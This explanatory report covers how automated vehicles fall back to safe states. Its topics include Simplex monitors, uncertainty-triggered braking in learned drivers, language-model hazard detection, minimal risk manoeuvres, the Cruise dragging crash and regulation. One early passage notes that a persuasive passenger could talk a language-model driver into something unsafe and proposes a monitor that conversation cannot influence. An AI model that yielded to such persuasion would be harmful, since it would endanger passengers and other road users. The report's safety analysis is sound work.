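The car should defer more to an instruction to stop than to other instructions, because stopping by mistake is usually safer than continuing by mistake. Even then, a car in a freeway lane should drive to the next safe place before it lets anyone out.

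Language models make it easier for passengers to give such instructions, and a persuasive passenger might talk a model into something unsafe. The evidence on this is thin. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested a related judgement, whether to intervene in unusual scenes around an air taxi, using text descriptions of the scenes. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose to intervene in 89 per cent of the dangerous scenes and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and the scenes involved unexpected objects, such as a fighter jet, rather than a passenger who insisted on continuing. A sensible precaution is to let the language model receive requests but leave the final check to separate software that no one can influence through conversation.

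### A simple controller in reserve

A decision to decline is of little use if the software that has become unreliable must also carry it out. The Simplex architecture keeps a separate, simpler controller ready. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

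- A high-performance controller normally drives. It may contain neural networks, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A safe controller can do less, but engineers can verify what it does.
- A monitor decides which of them is in command.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Consider a car moving at 15 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle, with a monitor that checks ten times a second. Before the next check, the complex controller could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, covering 1.5 metres and reaching 15.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed at 4 metres per second squared takes 28.9 metres. The monitor must therefore switch if the gap is less than about 30.4 metres.

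*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that computes the region the ego vehicle could reach and switches away from the complex controller if that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable.

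Some machines need only one emergency manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a preset roll and pull to keep aircraft from flying into the ground. No single manoeuvre is enough for a car, because braking to a halt is appropriate behind a queue but not in the middle of a junction. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore combines two backup controllers based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One still pursues a goal, such as reaching a stopping place, while the other only avoids collisions. Each starts slightly before the conditions it needs would fail.

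Engineers do not need to verify a backup controller in advance if the car checks each of the controller's plans before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can keep a system safe even when neither the main controller nor the backup is verified. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The fail-safe planner on the BMW at TUM works in a similar way.

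A safe controller can recover only from certain states, and the smaller that set is, the earlier the monitor has to interrupt normal driving. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) describe a system for mobile robots that addresses this by choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation. The system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a controller trained by imitation.

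Simplex works best when the monitor can measure the distance to danger. If the car cannot measure how deep the water is, or has missed an obstacle, nothing triggers the monitor to switch. Some researchers therefore use the learned controller's uncertainty as the trigger.

### Switching when the networks disagree

In reinforcement learning, a network can learn to estimate the long-term value of each action. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten such networks to drive a simulated truck on a one-way motorway. The truck could take an action only if the spread of the ten estimates for that action, divided by their average, was below 0.02. In ordinary driving this ratio was about 0.01. If no action met this limit, the truck stayed in its lane and braked at 4 metres per second squared.

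They then added a stopped vehicle, which had not appeared in the networks' training. Slower traffic in the next lane kept the truck from changing lanes. A standard single-network driver braked too late and crashed. The ten networks also gave the highest value to keeping speed, but their disagreement passed the limit as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range, at 200 metres. At 25 metres per second the truck needed only about 78 metres to stop, so it avoided the crash. If fog had cut its view to 60 metres, the same reaction would have come too late.

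In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, far faster than any in training. The networks' estimates agreed closely enough for gentle braking but not for a lane change. The truck declined to change lanes until the car had passed, then changed lanes and continued its trip.

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applies the same idea to intersections, where the fallback is to give way. The fallback removed every collision in tests that resembled the training data, and most collisions in tests where other cars drove faster than in training.

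Hoel and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, set separate limits for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in training. Their simulated truck crossed a busy junction with a restricted view, in 1,000 test runs:

| Limits on uncertainty | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32 s |
| Moderate aleatoric limit | 0.3% | 47 s |
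| Strict aleatoric limit | 0% | 71 s |
| Moderate aleatoric limit and an epistemic limit | 0% | 49 s |

With both limits, the truck waited about 31 extra minutes for each collision it avoided. With the strict aleatoric limit alone, it waited about 72 extra minutes for the same measured benefit, so distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty saved a good deal of time. The collision rates are not realistic, because the researchers made crossing cars ignore the truck to make differences between methods clearer. Having no collisions in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

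The fallback stopped the truck only if it could still stop before the junction. Otherwise, the truck followed the networks' recommendation, however uncertain it was. Hoel and colleagues explain that a truck that always stopped could end up stopped in the junction and cause more collisions. This is a simple form of the cost rule, since stopping becomes much riskier once the truck can no longer stop before the junction.

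### Tightening the limits gradually

A threshold treats a car that is barely over the limit the same as one that is completely lost. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use a control barrier function whose strictness varies continuously. Let *h* be the safety margin, Δ*h* its predicted change in the next step, and *σ* the uncertainty of the learned driver. Leaving out a correction for errors in the motion model, the car's command must satisfy

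*Δh + λh + δ(σ) ≥ 0*

The number *λ* sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. The adjustment *δ* is positive when uncertainty is low, which lets the car get closer to others. It becomes negative above the 95th percentile of uncertainty and falls twice as fast above roughly the 97th.

They tested this in simulated left turns across dense traffic at a junction without signals. "Violations" covers runs that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules:

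| Method | Completed the turn | Froze | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable barrier | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Fixed barrier | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| No barrier | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Recovery policy above a risk threshold | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% |

The fixed barrier had the fewest total violations mainly because the car hardly moved. Per 100 completed turns, it had 40 violations, compared with 9 for the adjustable barrier. This comparison may slightly understate how well fixed barriers can perform, because the car might have frozen less often with one designed to block less of the road.

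A violation rate of almost 8 per cent is still far too high for a real street. The design also loosens the barrier when the learned driver is confident, so it protects less against confident mistakes than a fixed barrier would. A safer variant would start with an adequate barrier, tighten it under uncertainty and never loosen it, though the car would probably freeze more often.

### Asking for help while learning

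*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that could ask an expert for advice, but only during training. The expert was a rule-based driver with complete information about the traffic. The car asked when its uncertainty was high compared with recent values, so the threshold changed as it learned. It then followed the expert for five steps and could not ask again for another five.

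In fairly dense traffic at unfamiliar junctions, the car trained with expert advice succeeded in 74 per cent of runs, against 67 per cent for a car that had learned alone. In the densest traffic, the figures were 61 and 55 per cent. Advice that lasted a single step brought no clear improvement, perhaps because one correction shows little of a whole manoeuvre. Raising the limit on advice from 50 to 75 per cent of training reduced success in the densest traffic to 47 per cent, lower than for the car that had learned alone.

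The researchers also tried a rule, applied after training, that slowed the car to a stop when aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of earlier values. The success rate in fairly dense traffic rose from 74 to 76 per cent, a smaller change than the variation of about five points between different training and test runs.

### Language models that choose a fallback

All these systems fall back on a response that engineers chose in advance. A language model might choose a better one in a scene that nobody foresaw, but it can take seconds to do so. AESOP, the system that Sinha and colleagues built, keeps the vehicle safe in the meantime:

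1. A fast detector compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from ordinary trips.
2. If nothing similar turns up, a slower language model begins to consider whether the scene is dangerous.
3. While it does so, the planner follows a path from which the vehicle can still reach each available fallback.
4. The vehicle then resumes its trip or carries out the fallback that the model selected.

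The third step usually makes the vehicle slow down. In 500 simulated drone flights, where the model had up to 1.5 seconds to answer, AESOP reached the selected landing area every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the delay reached it in 23 per cent of flights, and one that began planning only after the alarm reached it in 15 per cent. These results show that the chosen fallback stayed available, but they do not show that the model chose well.

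The guarantee also depends on a reliable upper limit on the delay. On the researchers' real drone hardware, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average to return a step-by-step answer over the internet. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover more than 280 metres in that time. Newer models can be much faster, but a lost radio connection could still delay an answer indefinitely, so the car needs a default response for when time runs out.

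For driving, Sinha and colleagues tested only the detection of strange scenes, such as a lorry carrying inactive traffic lights. Their best detector caught 95 per cent of these scenes, with false alarms in 5 per cent of ordinary ones, but it was given a perfect list of the objects in each scene. A detector that worked directly from camera images caught 86 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. When the test routes were removed from its stored examples, false alarms rose to 57 per cent because it flagged unfamiliar streets as possible dangers.

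*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system that does more of the slow reasoning beforehand. During normal operation, models that handle both images and text identify places to retreat to and anticipate what might go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system quickly plans a route to one of those places that avoids areas containing hazards. In the demonstrations, a drone looks for a safe roof to land on and avoids burning buildings, and a four-legged robot avoids chemical spills. A car could similarly keep track of the nearest lay-by that isn't flooded, although success with a drone is only indirect evidence that this would work in traffic.

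### Is more caution always safer?

A car in doubt should take the more cautious option at the kerb, where stopping does little harm. Elsewhere, stopping for false alarms can do more harm than stopping for genuine ones prevents. Suppose one alarm in 100 is genuine, and each genuine alarm would lead to 1,000 units of harm if the car did not stop. Stopping for all 100 alarms would prevent those 1,000 units, but would itself do 100 units of harm at the kerb and 5,000 in a freeway lane. Freeway stops are therefore worthwhile only if at least one alarm in 20 is genuine.

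Rapid switching between modes is another danger. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters that recalculate commands while the vehicle is moving can cause chattering, in which commands jump back and forth. If the estimated chance of harm goes from 4.8 to 5.3, 4.7, 5.2 and 4.6 per cent, a car with a 5 per cent threshold would reverse its decision four times in quick succession, and drivers behind it could not tell whether it was stopping.

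A stricter limit for resuming than for stopping, like the one for heavy rain, largely solves this. If the car begins its fallback above 5 per cent and resumes only below 2 per cent, an approach engineers call hysteresis, the same readings cause one change instead of four. The car will sometimes stay in the fallback longer than necessary. It should still be able to move to a stronger response immediately, since only the return to normal driving needs the delay.

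Caution can also move risk from the car's passengers to other people. Suppose a lane stop costs the operator 1 unit and everyone else 49. An operator that counts only its own cost will have the car stop when the chance of harm exceeds 0.1 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of harm, the car will stop, which imposes a total cost of 50 to avoid an expected cost of 10. Stopping may even improve the car's crash statistics if a driver further back has the resulting collision. Regulators therefore have good reason to count blocked lanes and delayed ambulances as well as the car's own crashes.

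A strong argument for caution is that the probabilities are often wrong, and a network that misses a hazard will output a low chance of harm. Designers can allow for this without making the car stop everywhere by having it act earlier, while the penalty for declining is still low. Suppose dirt is slowly building up on a car's cameras on a freeway. Leaving at the next exit carries a penalty of 5, so the car should leave if the chance of harm is above 0.5 per cent. Once it has passed the last exit for some distance, it can stop only in its lane, which carries a penalty of 50, and the threshold rises to 5 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, the car should therefore take the exit, but if it has already passed the exit, it should keep driving.

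## What happens when the car brings itself to a stop?

A car that decides to stop still has to drive to a stopping place, often with the same fault or in the same bad weather that made it decide to stop. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), call this drive a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The manoeuvre must aim at a minimal risk condition (MRC), which the rules define as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, though they do not require the remaining risk to be small.

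### From trigger to standstill

Under the EU rules, a minimal risk manoeuvre begins when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, when a fault prevents the automated driving system from driving, or after a crash. A passenger or an operator can also request one. The time available depends on the trigger. A car about to leave its service area may have several minutes to find a parking space, while one losing electrical power may have seconds.

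The ADS then chooses where to stop. Under the EU rules, this should be the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, but the rules do not rank the options.

When the car brings itself to a stop, the automated driving system (ADS) should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which gives drivers behind more time to react. From 100 kilometres per hour, the stop takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. The car may brake harder after a severe failure. If a fault has left it able to brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the same stop takes 14 seconds and 193 metres, so the ADS has to plan the stop based on its remaining braking capacity.

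Losing sensors limits where the car can go. If the sensors on its right side have failed, it cannot check for a cyclist there, and pulling over could be more dangerous than stopping in its lane. If every forward sensor fails at once, the car can only follow a path it checked earlier. From 15 metres per second, it needs almost four seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second could cover more than seven metres and end up in front of it.

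Backup sensors and power supplies reduce this danger, but identical backups can fail together, like two cameras in fog. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) therefore recommend using different designs where appropriate. They cite the nuclear industry, which learned that adding identical emergency generators could not make failure extremely unlikely.

The car must also warn its passengers and other road users that it is going to stop, for instance with its hazard lights. In the stop from 100 kilometres per hour, turning the lights on at the start of braking rather than at the end gives drivers behind seven more seconds of warning.

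### In the lane, at the roadside or in a car park

ISO 23793 is an international standard for these manoeuvres. According to Kröger and Brettin, its first part distinguishes stops in the lane from stops on the road shoulder. A draft second part sets minimum requirements and tests for a shoulder stop, covering the whole manoeuvre. A car in better condition may be able to leave the road and park.

A simple way to compare these places is to add up two risks:

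*total risk = (risk per minute of driving on) × (minutes to get there) + (risk per minute of standing there) × (minutes until someone moves the car)*

Suppose a car develops a fault on a freeway, and help takes 20 minutes to arrive. While stopped, the car faces 5 units of risk a minute in the lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and almost none in a car park. While driving on, it faces 1 unit a minute with a mild fault, 30 with a serious one and 300 with a severe one.

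| Place | Time to get there | Mild fault | Serious fault | Severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Almost none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| On the shoulder | Half a minute | 10.5 | 25 | 160 |
| In a car park | 4 minutes | 4 | 120 | 1,200 |

The best place to stop is the car park with the mild fault, the shoulder with the serious one and the lane with the severe one. It also depends on how quickly help arrives. If someone could move the car after two minutes, stopping in the lane would carry only 10 units of risk, making it better than the shoulder even with the serious fault.

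China's new mandatory standard ranks where a car should stop more clearly than the EU rules do. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a car with a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

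Some designs let a car with reduced abilities keep driving under tighter limits instead of stopping immediately. Kröger and Brettin cite research on these "restricted ODDs". Suppose a fault cuts a car's view to 12 metres. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can drive at up to 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour, and still stop for a stationary obstacle. At that speed it could reach a car park 400 metres away in 50 seconds. This would be sensible on a quiet street, but on a freeway a car moving that slowly is itself a hazard.

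### Why a minimal risk condition can be dangerous

Part of the problem is how to define an MRC. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an "attainable" MRC from an "expected" one. The attainable MRC is the state this particular car can reach, given the limits of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state the car ought to reach, regardless of the limits of its ADS.

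If an automated driving system can only brake in a straight line when something goes wrong, its attainable minimal risk condition (MRC) on a freeway is a stop in the lane. Its expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder if the shoulder is empty and the steering works. According to the Stanford analysis, SAE International's definition describes the attainable MRC. A manufacturer could therefore meet the definition with a less capable fallback, which is a good reason for regulators to use the expected MRC instead.

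Even the best stopping place within reach may be too dangerous. In a long tunnel with no shoulder, every stop blocks a lane. Kröger and Brettin suggest that such a road should perhaps be outside the ODD, even if the ADS can drive it perfectly well, because the car would have no acceptable place to stop. This rule would be costly for a robotaxi company because it could exclude many bridges and tunnels, but it would keep the car out of situations where every choice is bad.

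The danger from a fleet also depends on how often its cars stop and how long they stay stopped. Suppose 4,500 cars each drive ten hours a day and perform one MRM every 500 hours of driving, which makes 90 stops a day. If each stop lasts 20 minutes, the fleet's cars stand in these places for a total of 30 hours a day. Clearing each car in five minutes would cut that to 7.5 hours, as would having the cars stop a quarter as often.

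A stop can also become more dangerous over time. A car that is easy to see on the shoulder in the afternoon may be hard to see after dark, particularly if its battery is failing.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw the pedestrian into the next lane, into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, but it hit the pedestrian at about 19 miles per hour and ran over them before it stopped. It then set off again to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged them about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

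Lawyers for Cruise commissioned a technical report from the engineering firm Exponent. The report, published in January 2024, traces the dragging to an error by the ADS, which registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Its programmed response to a side impact was to get out of traffic rather than stay where it was.

The car had some evidence that this was wrong. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them as part of a person. The car could have gone as far as 100 feet before its second stop. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg and turning at a different speed from the others, which the software wrongly attributed to a faulty sensor. The car still had not recognised that anyone was underneath.

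Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Exponent was working for Cruise's side, but it had access to the car's data, and its conclusion is unflattering to the company.

The rule for declining shows how cautious the car should have been. Suppose we score the harm of moving off with a person underneath at 1,000, and the harm of standing in a city lane until help arrives at 5. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.5 per cent. If the car registers an impact while a pedestrian is close by, and then loses track of that pedestrian, the chance is far higher than that. As with the traffic officer hidden by a passing bus, the software needed to keep a person in its model after the sensors could no longer detect them.

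In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws wider lessons from the published investigations. He argues that the car should have responded to the danger developing beside it before the pedestrian landed in its path. He also criticises letting it move so readily after a collision, and considers the usual strategy of seeking an MRC inadequate in complicated situations like this one. That criticism seems right. Getting out of traffic is a sensible goal for a car with a flat tyre, but after a collision with a person, the car first needs to establish where that person is.

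Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Should a car move after a collision?

The EU rules do not settle the question that the Cruise crash raised. After a crash, the automated driving system must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The Cruise car did roughly that when it stopped and then tried to pull over. Other parts of the rules, such as the priority they give to protecting human life, clearly count against dragging someone, but they help only if the car has detected that the person is there.

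An early draft of the new global rules was stricter. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes it as requiring "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance supports reducing harm from collisions but objects that the wording appears to rely on help being nearby, when response times vary widely across the United States.

The objection has some merit, because a car that has lost a mirror on a dark freeway should not wait half an hour in the fast lane for a police officer. A better rule might be to keep the car still until the car, or a remote assistant who can clearly see the whole area around and beneath it, has established that moving won't endanger anyone. Cameras don't show everything under a car, so some cars would still have to wait for a person to come and look.

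### Getting a stranded car moving again

Most research and regulation on MRMs ends once the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin look at what should happen next, which depends heavily on why the car stopped. They list 27 reasons in three classes:

| Class | Reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failure within the ODD | 17 | Crash, software fault, lost radio connection, sudden ice, local fog |
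| Reaching or exceeding the ODD's limits | 4 | Unreliable sensor information, incorrect signs, a driver who does not take over |
| Unexpected, or not considered in the design | 6 | Conditions worse than the designers assumed, passengers who misbehave |

The classes overlap. Local fog is in the first class, but it would belong in the second for a car whose ODD excludes fog. The list is still useful because it separates situations that need different responses. A car that stopped for heavy rain can usually continue when the rain eases, while a car with a broken steering motor needs a tow truck.

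Existing rules cover the easy case, in which the cause of the stop has gone away. Under the EU rules, the car may leave its MRC once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the car resumes. They found no detailed rules for removing a car whose fault remains, or for handling one that has only partly recovered. For example, a car that has lost its backup power supply may drive normally, but a second failure could leave it unable to steer or brake.

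Under the EU rules, an operator, who may be in a remote centre, can ask the ADS to move the car to a better spot nearby at up to 6 kilometres per hour, if it can do so safely. The ADS still does the driving. A person standing within 10 metres can also drive the car by remote control at up to the same speed, if the car's design allows this.

At 6 kilometres per hour, a car takes a minute to move 100 metres. That is fine on a side street, but on a motorway other traffic would be passing it at 100 kilometres per hour. Kröger and Brettin warn that the radio connection could drop halfway, that a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, and that its movement could surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. An operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks, with little legal guidance on which to prefer.

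National rules also differ. In Germany, the operator can suggest a manoeuvre other than those the ADS proposes. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot leave the MRC by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the car.

To explore these decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew diagrams of what could follow from five of the 27 reasons, in two sessions with no more than eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases the car could reach an MRC, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. This method is good at revealing gaps in a plan, but it gives no estimate of how often each outcome would happen. The study also considered only private cars, and a fleet could have the added problem of several robotaxis stopping on the same stretch of shoulder.

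### The law at the limit

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must perform what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. A severe failure can also trigger one. The car can stop in an emergency lane, on a hard shoulder, on the ground beside the road, in the slowest lane or in its own lane.

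The EU rules cover vehicles that need no driver to take over. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added details for cars that park themselves. Such a car must go straight to a minimal risk condition (MRC) if it recognises damage or misuse. But if a brief error in its estimated position makes it appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside.

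The most recent rules are UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have similar content but different legal effects. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had approved them. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement. Unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027, it will become law and enter into force that day. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft. If it passes, it will not apply in countries that have objected or said that they do not intend to apply it.

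Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that such a regulation is formally established once the forum votes for it. Each member country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot. The vote alone therefore did not impose new duties on American carmakers.

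Both texts leave manufacturers much freedom in how the car stops. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach the safer state but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples given range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

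A separate proposal for the guidance, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that a car leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules, whether or not its ADS relies on a person as the fallback. This would help prevent manufacturers from treating a stop in the lane as good enough whenever someone is behind the wheel. However, the guidance cannot create new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes, so its influence will depend on how approval authorities use it.

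### "Mitigated" risk and unsafe stops

In May, experts changed the wording in Regulation 185 to "mitigated risk condition." The global regulation has the same change, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Neither amendment comes with a published reason.

The weaker wording no longer implies that every other available state would have been more dangerous, which a manufacturer could hardly prove for every stop, but it is also easier to meet. A car that stops in a freeway lane beside an empty shoulder may have reduced its risk compared with continuing to drive blind, even though it could easily have stopped somewhere safer. The requirement to aim for a safe place is therefore needed to rule out such stops, which the word "minimal" seemed to rule out already.

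This affects which failures regulators hear about. The UN rules require manufacturers to report an ADS that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), in a proposal on the reporting rules, interprets this narrowly to mean that a manufacturer need not report a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, partly because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. The requirement also does not cover conflicts with other road users while the car is in that condition.

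Regulators would probably still learn of a crash like Cruise's, because the draft global rules also required reports of crashes in which someone needs medical attention. They might not learn of a robotaxi that blocks the entrance to a fire station for ten minutes if nobody runs into it. The EU rules require each car to record when an MRM begins, when the car reaches its MRC, its position and the reason. A regulator could use these records to count how often a fleet stops in dangerous places, but it would first have to request them and decide which places are dangerous.

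## Can a person take over or help in time?

A car that cannot continue alone does not always have to stop, because a person may be able to take over or tell it what to do. At Level 3 that person is in the driver's seat, while a robotaxi's helper works remotely, perhaps from another continent. In both cases the help has to come while the car still has safe options.

### Ten seconds to respond

At Level 3, UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. Within four seconds of the request, the ADS must escalate it and add a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre sooner.

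At 130 kilometres per hour, the regulation's top speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop. For a limit known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the ADS must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the limit if the driver does nothing. At top speed, that is about 525 metres ahead, which is easy with a map.

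If the sensors first detect a stopped lorry at 200 metres, however, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, so the ADS has to brake without waiting for the driver. Takeover requests work for limits the car can foresee, but they cannot replace emergency braking.

Few drivers have ever received such a request on a public road, because Level 3 cars are rare. Mercedes-Benz no longer offers its Level 3 feature. BMW introduced one in Germany in 2024, for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and in December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on specified roads. In June 2026 only one company held a Californian permit to deploy a Level 3 car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), though holding a permit does not mean the company is selling the car.

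### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the evidence therefore comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a take-over request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

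Much of that range reflects how much time people had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers responded in an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A slow response in an unhurried test is therefore not a sign of danger.

Other differences matter more for design. The last column converts each one into distance at 130 kilometres per hour:

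| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower | 48 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower | 43 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster | 36 m |
| Audible request instead of a visual one alone* | 1.41 s faster | 51 m |
| Able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster | 20 m |

*Five or fewer studies.

The effect of practice suggests the overall average is too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the responses came from drivers who had just taken over in an earlier one. A driver who last had to take over months ago is more like a first-timer.

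An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. If a group's reaction times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow the usual lopsided spread (a log-normal distribution), about 3 drivers in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. The real share could be higher, because the reported averages left out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how much time would be safe, since a crash may depend on a very rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

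### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is wrong. Researchers separately record when the driver's gaze first moves, when it reaches the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes, but none of these times shows when the driver understands the situation.

A driver might be watching a film when the car asks for help because its lane is closed ahead. After 2.7 seconds, the driver has looked up, seen the cones and begun to steer left. An experimenter would record a normal takeover time, even though the driver has not yet checked the mirror and there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

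In some of the studies, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a warning sign. Surrounding traffic, by contrast, delayed drivers' responses by about half a second on average, probably because they looked around before acting.

Earlier reviews tried to estimate how long a driver needs to take over well. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds seems adequate. The UN minimum fits the second estimate, though it leaves little spare time for a driver who has to put down a laptop and move the seat forward.

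Regulation No. 157 also partly addresses the problem that a driver can hold the wheel without understanding what is happening on the road. Unless the driver actively overrides the system, a hand on the wheel ends the takeover request only if the car also confirms, by checking gaze or head movement, that the driver is attentive. A camera can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they have noticed a hazard such as a motorcycle.

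Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over, keeping them off handheld devices where a takeover request could be urgent, and developing longer-range sensors. They expect less benefit from new kinds of alarm. That seems right, because neither an excellent alarm nor a practised driver can make up for an alert that comes too late, as happened in some of the Tesla crashes.

### Confirming, advising and driving from a distance

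A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so it contacts a remote centre. Staff there may be able to do any of the following:

- Confirm a fact, for example that a traffic signal is dark and the car may proceed with care.
- Advise the car, for example by suggesting a path around a fallen tree.
- Drive the car themselves.

Companies differ on whether remote staff can drive a vehicle. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only give information or advice. Tesla told the same inquiry that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

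Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but its letter to Markey describes a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane. A specially trained agent prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Using it is closer to driving the car than to advising it, but the tool is sensible to have when the car would otherwise be left in the lane.

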